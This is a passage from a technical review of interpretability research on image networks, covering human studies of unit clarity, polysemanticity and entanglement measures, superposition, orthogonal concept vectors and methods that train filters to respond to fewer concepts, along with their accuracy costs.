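Colin and colleagues replaced the choice with two tasks that participants can't solve by ruling out a wrong answer. After studying a unit's images, participants either click on the place in a new image where they think the unit responds, or describe in their own words what it represents. A click on the spot that activates the unit most strongly scores 100, and chance is 50. Descriptions get one score for how well they match the unit's images and another for how well different people's descriptions agree.

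The main experiment analysed 13,400 responses from 377 participants on six vision transformers. It tested features from sparse autoencoders rather than filters. Median click scores ranged from 71 for DINOv2 to 86 for a standard classifier of similar size. Colin and colleagues treat each feature as standing for a single concept. If they are right, the number of concepts cannot explain the differences between networks, and having one concept is not enough to make a unit easy to understand. The comparison is weaker evidence for both conclusions if some features still mix concepts.

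Participants were also poor judges of their own understanding. They were most confident in their descriptions of DINOv2's features (3.68 on a five-point scale), although these features had the lowest click scores and the least agreement between descriptions. This is a reason to trust people's predictions more than their ratings of how clear a filter seems.

### Whether fewer parts help people

Claim (a) is that a concept vector is easier to read when it uses few filters. No study covered here tests this with concept vectors, but there is evidence from other kinds of explanation.

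In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021) ran experiments with 3,800 participants on models that predict apartment prices from either two or eight features. People who could see the workings of a model with two features were better at predicting its output, but they did not follow its advice more closely. People who could see a model's workings were also worse at noticing its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to deal with.

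In studies with people, Ramaswamy and colleagues (2023), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-Based Explanations*, found that explanations stop being useful beyond a limit of 32 concepts or fewer, whereas existing methods used hundreds or thousands. By analogy, people should be able to manage a concept vector with 16 filters but not one with 256. But the concepts in those explanations were already named, while a reader of a concept vector has to work out what each filter means. Sixteen filters that each respond to several unrelated things could be harder to use than 32 named concepts.

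Researchers have used word vectors, which represent each word as a list of numbers, to test whether sparse codes have clearer units. In a word-intrusion test, people see the words that score highest on one entry of the list, plus one word that does not belong, and try to pick out the intruder. They can do this only if the other words have something in common. *From superposition to sparse codes* (2025) describes a 2012 experiment of this kind by Murphy and colleagues. People's precision was 46 per cent for ordinary dense vectors and 92 per cent for sparse vectors without negative entries. The two kinds of vector predicted human behaviour and brain activity about equally well.

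This is the strongest evidence that sparsity helps people, but it doesn't apply directly to concept vectors. Murphy and colleagues learned new entries along with the sparse code, so the units changed, whereas making a trained network's concept vectors sparser leaves its filters unchanged. The experiment also removed negative entries, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from sparsity.

Single filters may not be the clearest units available. *From superposition to sparse codes* also reports work from 2023 in which combinations of units captured coherent features better, on average, than individual units. Bau and colleagues found that random mixtures match fewer concepts, but the two findings are compatible because researchers can choose a combination for its clarity.

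### SemanticLens: clarity and polysemanticity

A filter that responds to dots, honeycombs and perforated metal gets the same count as one that responds to dots, dogs and trucks. Several newer measures are designed to distinguish such filters by how closely related each filter's images are, and they don't need a list of labels.

Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, collect the images that activate a filter most and crop them to the part that matters. They pass the crops through a large pretrained network, such as CLIP or DINOv2, which turns each crop into a vector. Crops with similar content get vectors that point in similar directions. They then compute two scores:

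clarity = average cosine similarity over all pairs of crops

polysemanticity = 1 − cosine similarity between the summed vectors of two groups of crops

A standard clustering algorithm forms the two groups. The table shows the formulas' results for three invented filters, each with 20 crops split into two groups of ten.

| What the crops show | Similarity within a group | Similarity between groups | Clarity | Polysemanticity |
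|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dots and honeycombs | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.69 | 0.27 |
| Dogs and trucks | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.43 | 0.88 |
| No common theme | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.29 |

The polysemanticity score clearly separates the dots filter from the one for dogs and trucks. But it barely separates the dots filter from one with no theme, because splitting a set of unrelated images in two gives groups with similar averages. The clarity score does separate the dots filter from the one with no theme, so a researcher needs both scores. The polysemanticity formula also ignores group sizes, so if the algorithm puts one stray image in its own group, the score can be as high as for an even split.

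The result for dots also depends on the pretrained network. A network that learned from captions might place a polka-dotted dress far from a honeycomb, because captions usually name objects rather than patterns. Cropping reduces this problem but may not remove it.

Dreyer and colleagues compared their scores with the judgements of more than 218 people on Mechanical Turk. In the polysemanticity study, participants saw a neuron's 20 most activating crops and said whether they saw one theme, two, three or more, or none. Dreyer and colleagues counted "one" as 0, "two" and "three or more" as 1, and "none" as 0.5. Control questions showed crops from either one clear neuron or two mixed together, and excluding participants who often got these wrong left 85 of 108. In a separate study, participants rated how easily they could understand a neuron's common theme. The computed scores correlated with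 people's answers at 0.74 or more, and the polysemanticity score predicted the number of themes better than clarity did.

These are the only studies here in which people count a unit's themes. They do not show whether people understand neurons better when they have fewer themes, because Dreyer and colleagues report the theme counts and the ease ratings from separate studies. Asking people for both the count and the rating on the same neurons would test claim (b) with a count that needs no labels.

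The computed scores suggest that filters with fewer concepts are not always easier to understand. Dreyer and colleagues trained four networks either to tell animals from objects or to distinguish 26 classes. In three of the four, the harder 26-class task raised both clarity and polysemanticity. For ResNet-34, clarity rose from 37 to 44 per cent and polysemanticity from 85 to 92 per cent. One possible explanation is that neurons went from no clear theme to two, which would make them easier to understand while raising the number of concepts.

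### The Polysemanticity Index

*Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions* proposes a score that is high only if a filter's images pass three tests. Gupta and Kumar embed the 50 image patches that activate a filter most with CLIP, sort them into two to five clusters, and measure:

- **S**, how well separated the clusters are. For each patch this is (b − a) / max(a, b), where a is the average distance to its own cluster and b the average distance to the nearest other cluster.
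- **Q**, how closely the clusters match the class labels of the images, from 0 (no relation) to 1 (a perfect match).
- **D**, how clearly each cluster can be named. This is the gap between a cluster's similarity to its best-matching text phrase and its similarity to the second best, averaged over clusters.

They compare each value with the value expected by chance and convert the difference into a number from 0 to 1, where 0.5 means chance level. They then multiply the three numbers, so a filter at chance level on all three scores 0.125.

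With one minus cosine similarity as the distance, S is 0.50 for the invented dots filter, 0.78 for dogs and trucks, and 0 for the filter with no theme, which is a sensible order. The other two components, Q and D, could change that order. Q is high whenever the clusters match different classes, so dots and honeycombs can score as well as dogs and trucks. D is higher for clusters with clear names but doesn't involve comparing the names with each other, so two clusters that both get the name "dog face" from CLIP could score well. D can also be low for a clear cluster, because the list contains six phrasings of every name and the two best matches may be phrasings of the same name.

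A more basic problem is that, for S, the comparison with chance can't show whether the clusters are real. Gupta and Kumar describe applying the same random rotation to all the patch vectors. This leaves every distance between patches unchanged, so S should stay the same apart from small variations in the clustering. Yet the paper reports that the calibrated S separates real filters from the chance baseline perfectly, which the procedure it describes could not achieve. The paper is also inconsistent about how well the full index separates them. For the last group of layers, its text gives 0.599 and its table gives 0.987, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

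The index has not been validated with people, and its rankings are unstable. With 40 patches instead of 50, the ranking of filters correlated at only 0.42 with the original. With a different text encoder, the values of D correlated at 0.21 with the old ones.

Gupta and Kumar tested whether the clusters affect the filters' activations in ten filters with high scores. When they replaced the most activating patch in an image with another from the same cluster, the filter's activation rose. When they used a patch from the filter's other cluster, it fell. They take this as evidence that the clusters are real. But a filter that responds strongly to both dogs and trucks should respond to either patch, so the drop is hard to reconcile with the idea that these filters detect two concepts equally well.

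### The entropy score in Chain-of-Explanation

*CoE* (Chain-of-Explanation; Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses words instead of image vectors. For each filter, Yu and colleagues take 15 image patches and ask GPT-4o, a model that handles both text and images, to give three short descriptions of each, such as "shark", "water" and "blue". Another language model merges descriptions with the same meaning. The score is the entropy of the resulting descriptions, calculated with the same formula as the disentanglement score. Here p is each description's share of the total, and the base of the logarithm is n, the number of different descriptions. If n is below 15, Yu and colleagues add dummy descriptions that each occur once until n is 15. They interpret a score near 1 as high polysemanticity.

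The score doesn't reliably separate related concepts from unrelated ones, as three invented filters show:

- **Sharks:** all 15 patches get "shark", "water" and "blue". The score is 0.70, although the filter could hardly be more consistent.
- **Dogs and trucks:** eight patches get "dog", "fur" and "brown", and seven get "truck", "wheel" and "road". The score is 0.85.
- **Dots:** every patch gets "dots". Five also get "dress" and "red", five get "honeycomb" and "yellow", and five get "metal" and "grey". The score is again 0.85.

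The shared description lowers the dots filter's score, but the different objects and colours raise it by about as much. The score measures how varied the descriptions are, and variety can come from the backgrounds or from several true descriptions of the same thing. Both can also raise the average of 13 concepts per channel that Yu and colleagues report for ResNet-152, where a filter for sharks in blue water would count as three concepts.

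The score matched human judgement about which of two filters was more polysemantic in 75 per cent of 300 pairs, where guessing would give 50 per cent. The comparison does not single out pairs in which one filter has several related concepts and the other has several unrelated ones, the pairs that a plain count gets wrong.

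## Whether the count measures entanglement

Schwalbe credits the number of concepts per filter with measuring entanglement as well as interpretability. Two concepts are entangled if nobody can read or change the information about one without the other. In practice, researchers use the word for three different conditions:

- One filter takes part in several concepts.
- Two concept vectors are not orthogonal, which means that they do not meet at a right angle. The usual measure is their cosine similarity, which is 0 for orthogonal vectors, 1 for vectors in the same direction and −1 for opposite ones.
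- Two concepts tend to occur in the same images, as dogs and grass do.

The number of concepts per filter measures only how much concepts share filters. The other two conditions can be present when this number is low and absent when it is high.

### Examples with two filters

Suppose a layer has two filters, and the concept vectors are (1, 1) for "dog" and (1, −1) for "grass". The dog reading is the sum of the two filters' activities, and the grass reading is filter 1 minus filter 2. Each filter has a count of two because both concepts use it. But the vectors are orthogonal, so an engineer can raise the dog reading without changing the grass reading by adding the same amount to both filters. Switching off a single filter would disturb both readings.

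Now suppose the vectors are (1, 0) and (0, 1), so each filter has a count of one. If the two filters' activities correlate at 0.9 on real images, perhaps because most of the dogs stand on grass, each filter predicts 81 per cent of the variance in the other. That makes it hard to tell which filter drives a prediction. A linear model fitted to both would need about five times as many images to estimate its weights as precisely as it could with uncorrelated filters, since 1 / (1 − 0.9²) ≈ 5.3.

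The table compares these vectors with a pair that overlaps. Both filters have the same variance.

| Concept vectors | Correlation between filters | Concepts per filter | Cosine similarity | Correlation between readings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) and (1, −1) | 0.9 | 2 and 2 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 0.9 | 1 and 1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| (1, 0) and (1, 1) | 0 | 2 and 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 |

When the filters are correlated, the concept vectors that share both filters give independent readings, and the vectors that share none give readings that are hard to tell apart. Judging entanglement by the number of concepts per filter would wrongly rank the vectors that share filters as the more entangled ones.

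Even the overlapping vectors in the last row lose no information, because subtracting one reading from the other recovers filter 2. Overlap makes separate readings impossible only when one vector is a combination of the others, which must happen when there are more concepts than filters.

The count does give some information about overlap. Two vectors can have a non-zero dot product only if they share a filter, so if no filter has more than one concept, all the vectors are orthogonal. A count above one guarantees overlap only if no weight is negative, and even then the overlap can be tiny. For example, the vectors (1, 0.01) and (0.01, 1) give both filters a count of two, but their cosine similarity is only 0.02.

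### Rotating a layer

Rotating the vectors (0, 1) and (1, 0) by 45 degrees gives (1, 1) and (1, −1), ignoring length. Bau and colleagues similarly rotated all 256 filters in AlexNet's last convolutional layer, replacing them with random mixtures of the originals. This reduced the number of unique detectors by 80 per cent.

The large drop after rotation suggests that directions matching nameable concepts are unusual and that training lines them up with the filters. If most directions matched such concepts, a rotation would change which concepts have a detector but not how many do. Bau and colleagues also tried smaller rotations and found that the further they turned the layer, the fewer concepts matched a unit, which supports the same explanation.

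Zhou and colleagues checked that a network can still learn from the rotated activations. They kept AlexNet's convolutional layers fixed and retrained the layers after them. Accuracy rose from 50.3 per cent to 51.9 without the rotation and to 51.7 with it. They also repeated the full rotation ten times on two AlexNets, one trained on scenes and one on objects, and both had fewer detectors afterwards. The scene network lost more detectors, but it also started with more.

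The filters' own axes are therefore special, but information in other directions is not necessarily entangled. Rotating the layer and its concept vectors together changes only how the concepts share filters. The rotation preserves all lengths and angles, so the cosine similarities between concept vectors and the accuracy of every linear detector stay the same.

The rotation could raise or lower the number of concepts per filter, depending on how the researcher counts them, although the layer holds exactly the same information. A vector that used one filter would typically use all 256 after the rotation, with weights of around 0.06. If the researcher counts non-zero weights, the number of concepts per filter therefore rises to the number of concepts tested, and the layer looks more entangled. If the researcher counts IoU scores above 0.04, the number probably falls, because few of the rotated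 units match any concept, and the layer looks less entangled.

### Why the filters' axes are special

The likely reason is the activation function, a simple operation that most networks apply to each filter's output separately. The most common one, ReLU, replaces negative values with zero. In *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022) studied changes to a layer's values before the activation function and worked out which ones the next layer can undo. With ReLU, the next layer can undo reordering the filters or multiplying a filter by a positive number, but not a general rotation. (Bau and colleagues could rotate their layer without loss because they did so after the activation function.) Without an activation function, the next layer can undo any rotation, so there is no obvious reason for training to line concepts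 up with filters.

Godfrey and colleagues tested this by repeating the rotation experiment on three networks trained to recognise objects. Rotating the layer lowered the share of units that matched a concept in an ordinary ResNet-50, left it unchanged in a ResNet-50 without the ReLU at the end of each block, and raised it in ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional network that also has no activation function at that point.

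The two networks without the activation function had far fewer matching units to begin with, so their counts could not fall as far. That could hide a small drop, but it can't explain the rise in ConvNeXt. One would also expect a low starting count if the filters' axes were no better than random directions.

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, say that a layer has a "privileged basis" if something in the network's design, such as an activation function, makes the individual units' axes special. They argue that asking whether a single unit is interpretable makes sense only in such a layer. Elsewhere, such as in the running total to which each layer of a transformer adds its output, a count of concepts per filter describes an arbitrary set of axes.

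Batch normalization is a common technique that rescales each filter's activity to a standard mean and spread during training. When Bau and colleagues added it to AlexNet, accuracy rose from 50.0 to 50.5 per cent, but the number of unique detectors fell significantly. They suspect that batch normalization makes it easier for the network to rotate its axes during training, and so has an effect similar to their random rotations.

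They did not test this explanation, and there are reasons to doubt it. Batch normalization rescales each filter separately without mixing them, and the ReLU still acts on each filter afterwards. ResNets also use batch normalization, yet the ordinary ResNet-50 lost matching units when Godfrey and colleagues rotated it, so its axes were still special. A ResNet also had the most unique detectors of the architectures Zhou and colleagues compared. Something else may have caused the drop in AlexNet.

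### When concepts outnumber filters

When a layer represents more concepts than it has filters, some vectors must overlap and some filters must serve several concepts. This is called superposition, and Elhage and colleagues studied when it benefits a network.

They trained very small networks to compress a list of features x into a shorter list h and then reconstruct it:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

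Each column of W is the direction for one feature, and b is a list of constants. Each artificial feature is zero with probability S and otherwise has a random value between 0 and 1. Elhage and colleagues call S "sparsity", but here it means that a feature is rare, not that its vector uses few filters. The table shows how a network stored five features of unequal importance in two numbers.

| How often each feature is absent | What the network stored |
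|---|---|
| Never | The two most important features, at right angles |
| 80% of the time | The four most important features, as two pairs of opposite directions |
| 90% of the time | All five features, as the corners of a pentagon |

A single number can represent two concepts that point in opposite directions. Suppose h = dog − forklift. If only one of the two is present, ReLU(h) gives the dog's value and ReLU(−h) gives the forklift's. If both are present at equal strength, h is zero and so are both outputs. Two independent concepts would interfere in 25 per cent of images if each appeared in half of them, but in only 1 per cent if each appeared in a tenth. Concepts that almost never occur together, like dogs and forklifts, can therefore share a filter with very little interference.

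The pentagon has a different drawback. Neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart, with a cosine of 0.31, and the others are 144 degrees apart, with a cosine of −0.81. If the vectors have length 1 and one feature is fully active, there are false readings of 0.31 for its two neighbours and −0.81 for the other two features. ReLU removes the negative readings. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) accordingly treats positive overlap as the harmful kind. Adding a constant of −0.31 would remove the false readings of 0.31 too, but it would lower the true reading from 1 to 0.69.

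Larger layers have much more room for nearly orthogonal vectors. If 682 concepts share 256 filters, at least one pair of vectors must have a cosine similarity of about 0.05 or more in absolute value, but even random directions typically overlap by only 0.06. With random directions, the error in reading one concept would grow with the number of other concepts active, from around 0.2 with ten fully active to 0.6 with a hundred. Such a layer could therefore work well if each image contained only a few of the concepts. Every filter would still take part in all 682 concepts, the highest possible count, even though the vectors would be almost orthogonal.

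The count doesn't measure superposition either. Because h has no activation function, rotating all the directions in the pentagon together doesn't change the network's output, but it can change the count. If one corner lies on the first unit's axis, the first unit takes part in five features and the second in four. After a rotation of ten degrees, both take part in all five.

Elhage and colleagues also distinguish superposition from the sharing of units. They call a layer "basis-aligned" if every feature has a single unit, and partially basis-aligned if every feature's vector is sparse. The two pairs of opposite directions can combine superposition with sparse vectors, because four features can share two dimensions while each uses only one unit.

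*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, instead measures superposition by the number of features per dimension that can be read back, which depends on how they are read. If one number stores both a dog feature and a forklift feature, a linear method can't recover both values, but ReLU can whenever only one of the two is present. The survey also warns that storing features is easier than computing with them. For certain families of tasks, a network needs more units to compute all the answers than to store them.

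### Tests in vision models

Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear how far their results generalise to real networks. Barez and colleagues still describe superposition in large language models as a hypothesis. They point out that polysemantic neurons do not prove it, because Lecomte and colleagues showed in 2024 that such neurons can arise even when there are enough neurons for every feature. A high count of concepts per filter is therefore weak evidence of superposition.

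Testing for superposition in image models is difficult because nobody has a complete list of the features these models have learned. *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment* (2025) tests for it indirectly, by comparing pairs of networks that differ only in their random starting weights. If both networks learn similar features but pack them into their neurons differently, the neurons should match poorly, and separating the features should improve the match. Separating the features with sparse autoencoders did improve the match for ResNet-50 and the vision transformer ViT-B/16, by an amount that depended on layer depth.

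Superposition would produce this result, but there is another possible explanation. Two networks could each have enough neurons for all their features and still mix those features differently across the neurons, for example through a rotation. Separating the features would improve the match in that case too.

*Do VLMs Have Bad Eyes?* (2025) studies single neurons in a model that handles both images and text, using pictures of coloured shapes. One neuron responds most to squares, circles and the colour pink, and another to circles, pentagons and objects in the middle of the picture. The paper hypothesizes that sharing neurons between concepts leads the model to attach properties to the wrong objects. For example, if the same neuron responds to "red" and "square", the model might confuse a red circle with a green square.

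The paper's measure of sharing is less convincing than its examples. For a pair of features, the measure takes the fraction of each neuron's response that belongs to either feature and adds these fractions up over the 1,000 most selective neurons. A neuron that responds only to red adds 1 to the score for "red" and "square", and so does a neuron that responds equally to both. The score can therefore be high even if no neuron responds to both features.

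### Entangled concept vectors

Concept vectors can also overlap because of the images researchers use to find them. *Explaining Explainability* (Nicolson, Schut and colleagues, 2024) defines a concept's vector as entangled with a second concept if images containing the second concept always score higher on that vector than images without it. For instance, a vector for "red" is entangled with "triangle" if every image with a triangle scores higher on it than every image without one.

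Hardly any pair of concepts would meet this definition on real photographs, because a single exception violates it. In practice, Nicolson and colleagues use cosine similarity. They train several vectors for each concept, each with a different random set of images as negative examples, and average the similarities between the two concepts' vectors.

To control which concepts occur together, they generated pictures of coloured, textured shapes. They trained one network on each of three versions of this dataset:

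| Which objects can be red | Similarity between "red" and "triangle" |
|---|---|
| Any shape | No positive similarity |
| Only triangles, which can also have other colours | Slightly positive |
| Only triangles, and every triangle is red | Almost as high as between two vectors for the same concept |

If red objects and triangles are always the same objects in the dataset behind the last result, no image from it can distinguish the two concepts, and the network doesn't need to. The result therefore doesn't show that the network confused concepts it could have separated. A count of concepts per filter probably wouldn't show the differences between the three networks, because ordinary training gives almost every filter a non-zero weight in every vector.

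The vectors for colours that exclude each other had negative similarities, so the vector for "red" also meant "not green" and "not blue". The effect was weaker with six colours than with three. This fits the geometry, since k evenly spread vectors that add up to zero have pairwise cosine similarities of −1 / (k − 1), which is −0.5 for three colours and −0.2 for six. Nicolson and colleagues point out that superposition can't be the cause, since their network had more neurons than concepts. It also isn't clear that orthogonal vectors would be better here, because knowing that an object is red tells us that it isn't green.

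Overlap also affects TCAV scores, which are meant to show whether a network relies on a concept. The score is the share of a class's images for which a small step along the concept vector raises the network's output for that class. Nicolson and colleagues computed it for the class "striped triangles". When any shape could be red, only the vectors for stripes and triangles had high scores in several layers. The vector for "red" had high scores too when only triangles could be red.

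They consider this score misleading. The network correctly classified all 2,374 test images with striped triangles, so it is unlikely to have needed the colour. But this doesn't completely rule out that it used the colour. Red is a reliable sign of a triangle in that dataset, so the network could treat it as extra evidence and still recognise triangles of other colours. Showing the network a red striped square would be a more direct test.

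Even a slight overlap can greatly change the TCAV score, because it depends only on whether the class score rises, not by how much. Suppose the class score depends only on movement in the "triangle" direction and rises with it. If the vector for "red" has a cosine similarity of just 0.1 with that direction, a small step along the "red" vector raises the class score for every image, so "red" gets the maximum TCAV score.

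The choice of negative examples can also create overlap. Nicolson and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 to recognise melanoma and looked for vectors for the features that doctors examine. With random images as negative examples, the detectors for these features were only 50 to 65 per cent accurate. With images that doctors had labelled as lacking the feature, accuracy rose to between 60 and 75 per cent, but the vectors for features with opposite meanings were now often the most similar. The vector for "regular vascular structures", for example, had a similarity of 0.11 with the one for "irregular vascular structures" and of zero or less with those for all the other features, probably because the two vectors had the same negative examples. Nicolson and colleagues conclude that neither set of vectors gives meaningful TCAV scores for the medical features.

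The network and its filters were the same in both cases, so the similarity between concept vectors does not depend only on the network. On ordinary photographs, the vector for "sidewalk" was most similar to those for "bicycle", "road" and "hedge". "Hedge" was among them partly because many of the example hedges grew beside a path or road.

### Making concept vectors orthogonal

One response is to find all the concept vectors together and penalise overlap. *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* does this for a network that has already been trained, by minimising

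error of the individual vectors + α × (sum of squared cosine similarities between different concepts)

The number α sets the strength of the penalty on overlap between vectors. If α is zero, each vector depends only on its own concept's labels, while a very large α makes the vectors orthogonal but they no longer point towards their concepts. A variant penalizes chosen pairs more heavily, so that the penalty mostly affects the vectors that overlap too much.

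The paper tests the method on VGG16 and ResNet-18, using photographs of faces with 40 labelled attributes and artificial pictures of birds. The vectors became almost perfectly orthogonal, and on average they detected their concepts nearly as well as before. For VGG16 on faces, values of α between 0.0001 and 1 even improved detection slightly, perhaps because the vectors for related concepts could adjust to each other. Among individual concepts, "pale skin" became easier to detect, "black hair" hardly changed, and "young" had the largest drop in detection.

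The benefits of orthogonal vectors are clearest when researchers use them to change a network's output. In an image-generating network, adding the ordinary vector for "necktie" to a face also added a moustache and glasses, because these attributes often occur together in the photographs. Adding the orthogonal vector produced a necktie with much less effect on the rest of the face. This result rests on a few example pictures.

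In a second, quantitative test, the researchers added a timestamp to 40 per cent of the photographs of blond people and 0.5 per cent of the others, so that the network learned to associate timestamps with blond hair. They also added a white box to half of the images with a timestamp and a tenth of those without. Removing the ordinary timestamp direction from the network's activations made it slightly more accurate on images with timestamps but much less accurate on clean images. Removing the orthogonal direction worked well on both.

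The penalty doesn't change the filters or make the concept vectors sparse. It depends only on the angles between the vectors, so 40 orthogonal vectors can each use every filter in the layer, which gives every filter a count of 40. Readings along orthogonal vectors can also be correlated. For example, the readings along (1, 0) and (0, 1) are correlated when the two filters are.

The method also needs many more filters than concepts. VGG16's last convolutional layer has 512 filters for the 40 face attributes, which is plenty. In AlexNet's fifth layer, at most 256 of the 682 Broden vectors could be orthogonal to one another, so a researcher would have to decide which concepts most need to be separate.

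## Training filters to respond to fewer concepts

Researchers can also train a network to have more selective filters. They add a term to the loss, or a constraint on a layer, that pushes each filter towards a single class, object part or concept. If claim (b) is right, the resulting network should be easier to interpret, but it may be less accurate.

### How the training works

Zhang, Wu and Zhu (2017), in *Interpretable Convolutional Neural Networks*, train each filter in the top layers to detect one part of one kind of animal, such as a cat's head. For maps with n × n positions, they define n² + 1 templates. Each of the first n² shows a compact spot of activity around a different position, and the last shows no activity at all. The extra loss for a filter is

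loss = −(mutual information between the filter's maps and the templates)

Mutual information measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The loss is low if a filter's map shows whether the image belongs to the filter's category, and if the filter's activity in images from that category is concentrated in one place. A filter's category is the one that activates it most, so nobody has to label parts. The network also multiplies each map by a template centred on the map's peak and sets negative results to zero. With the paper's settings, this erases all activity more than a quarter of the map's width from the peak.

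Liang, Ouyang and colleagues aim for one class per filter in *Training Interpretable Convolutional Neural Networks by Differentiating Class-specific Filters*. They learn a table of gates with values from 0 to 1, one for each pair of class and filter in the last convolutional layer. In some passes through the training images, the network multiplies every filter's map by the filter's gate for the image's true class. A filter whose gate for "plane" is 0 then contributes nothing when the image shows a plane. The training minimises

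error without gates + λ₁ × (error with gates) + λ₂ × (amount by which the gates' sum exceeds a limit)

Every filter's largest gate has to equal 1, so each filter serves at least one class. The finished network runs without the gates.

Concept whitening works with chosen concepts instead of classes. Chen, Bei and Rudin (2020), in *Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Recognition*, replace one batch normalization layer with two steps. Whitening gives all the filters' outputs a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 and removes the correlations between them. A rotation then lines up chosen filters with chosen concepts by maximising

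average output of filter 1 on images of concept 1 + average output of filter 2 on images of concept 2 + …

The outputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance before the rotation, so rotating them does not reintroduce correlations. The concept images can come from a separate dataset, such as COCO, from which Chen and colleagues cropped theirs. Converting an already trained network took only one more pass through its training images.

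Varshneya, Ledent and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Interpretable Concept Groups in CNNs*, divide each layer's filters into groups before training and let the network determine what each group detects. One loss term makes filters in the same group active in the same areas, using a graded version of IoU. Another keeps each filter's activity close to its centre. A third term, the block norm, replaces the usual penalty on squared weights with the sum of the groups' weight sizes:

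block norm = ‖weights of group 1‖ + ‖weights of group 2‖ + …

This works like an L1 penalty on whole groups instead of single weights. Varshneya and colleagues assign several filters to each concept because they hope a group will capture it more robustly than one filter. They therefore give up claim (a), few filters per concept, to pursue claim (b).

### Scores that favour the method

Most of these methods do well on measures that closely resemble what they were trained to improve.

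Zhang and colleagues score a filter by how often it finds an animal part. For each part, they compute the share of images containing it in which the filter's marked area overlaps the part with an IoU above 0.2. The filter's score is the highest of these shares. In networks that recognise one kind of animal, the average score rose from 0.35 to 0.65 for AlexNet and from 0.50 to 0.77 for VGG-16. But they computed the scores after applying the mask to the maps. The mask guarantees a compact area of activity, which makes a good overlap with a compact part more likely.

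Their other measure is how much the distance between a filter's peak and fixed landmarks, such as the animal's head, varies from image to image. It is fairer because the mask doesn't move the peak and the landmarks weren't used in training. For AlexNet, the standard deviation of this distance fell from 14.6 to 9.1 per cent of the image's diagonal on a collection of 30 animals.

Neither measure counts the concepts a filter responds to, so a filter that finds heads in 65 per cent of images and legs in 60 per cent gets the same part score as one that finds only heads. The filters also mostly detected heads, so the layer may have few unique detectors.

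One of the measures reported for the class-specific gates was fixed in advance. It is the average value of the gates, and multiplying it by the number of classes gives a graded count of classes per filter. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the limit on the gates allowed exactly one class per filter, and the count was one. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, the count was about 1.6.

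Liang and colleagues also compute the mutual information between each filter's average activation and each class, keep the highest value for each filter, and average these values over the filters. On CIFAR-10, this average rose from 0.112 to 0.160. The maximum for ten equally common classes is about 0.325, so even the trained filters were far from perfect indicators of a class.

Liang and colleagues ran a more convincing test by removing the filters with gates above 0.5 for "plane". The network could then no longer recognise planes, whereas an ordinary network still could after losing the 10 per cent of its filters most active on planes. An engineer can therefore use the gates to find which filters to remove to disable a class. The result also means that the network has less redundancy if those filters fail.

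Concept whitening removes correlations between filters by construction, so their absence is not evidence of interpretability. Chen and colleagues also measure purity, the probability that a random image of a concept scores higher on the concept's filter than a random image of something else. Whitened filters generally had higher purity than both the best ordinary filter and TCAV's concept vectors. However, purity is nearly the same thing the rotation was optimized for, although the test images were new. TCAV's vectors may also have been at a disadvantage because they were trained to separate COCO crops from whole scene photographs but tested on separating COCO crops from each other.

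Few filters are aligned with a concept. In the purity test, Chen and colleagues aligned seven filters at a time, while the last layers of ResNet-18 have 512 filters each. The rotation also changes the other 505, but the objective doesn't encourage them to match nameable concepts, so the layer's average number of concepts per filter could stay the same or go up.

Even an aligned filter may not detect the concept it is named after, so relying on the name can be misleading. In the second layer of ResNet-18, the "airplane" filter responded most to white or grey objects on blue backgrounds. As a result, a photograph of a blue bed ranked higher on "airplane" than on "bed" when whitening was applied to an early layer. The order reversed when it was applied to later layers. Chen and colleagues treat such results as a way to discover what an early layer uses to approximate a concept.

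Whitening can also distort concepts that occur together, such as "airplane" and "sky", and Chen and colleagues warn that removing all correlation between them may be too strict. The distortion grows with the correlation. If the best detectors for two concepts correlate at 0.5, their directions are 60 degrees apart, and each must turn by 15 degrees to make them perpendicular. Each new detector can still correlate at cos 15° ≈ 0.97 with the one it replaces. If the original correlation is 0.9, this falls to 0.85. Chen and colleagues suggest allowing correlated filters within a general topic and removing correlations only between topics.

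Varshneya and colleagues use the measure that is most independent of the training loss. They count unique detectors with Network Dissection, and none of their loss terms uses the Broden labels that Network Dissection relies on. The table sums these counts over AlexNet's five convolutional layers.

| Training images | Ordinary training | Block norm only | All three terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places365 | 130 | 173 | 185 |
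| Places365, with batch normalization | 148 | 157 | 166 |
| ImageNet | 136 | 137 | 141 |

On Places365 without batch normalization, most of the gain came from the block norm alone. This suggests that sparse weights can help without a term that constrains where filters are active. However, the ordinary networks were pretrained ones from public repositories, so other differences in training may explain part of the gain. The improvement on ImageNet was small enough that a different random initialization might have erased it.

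A test on artificial pictures is easier to interpret. Each picture contained two coloured shapes, and the network only had to detect whether one was a square. There were 15 possible concepts: three colours, three shapes and their nine combinations. With ordinary training, the second layer had detectors for ten of these concepts, but none that detected a shape regardless of its colour. With all three extra terms, it had detectors for 14. The extra terms led the network to separate concepts that its task did not require.

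### The cost in accuracy

The table gives examples of the change in accuracy for each method, in per cent.

| Method | Network and task | Ordinary | Modified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretable CNN | VGG-16, one animal against the rest | 98.7 | 95.4 |
| Interpretable CNN | VGG-16, six animals | 89.7 | 91.6 |
| Class-specific gates | ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 91.7 | 91.9 |
| Class-specific gates | ResNet-18, ImageNet | 69.8 | 67.8 |
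| Concept whitening | ResNet-18, Places365 | 54.5 | 53.9 |
| Concept whitening | ResNet-50, Places365 | 54.7 | 54.9 |
| Concept groups | AlexNet, Places365 | 51.1 | 50.5 |
| Concept groups | VGG-16, ImageNet | 71.8 | 70.6 |

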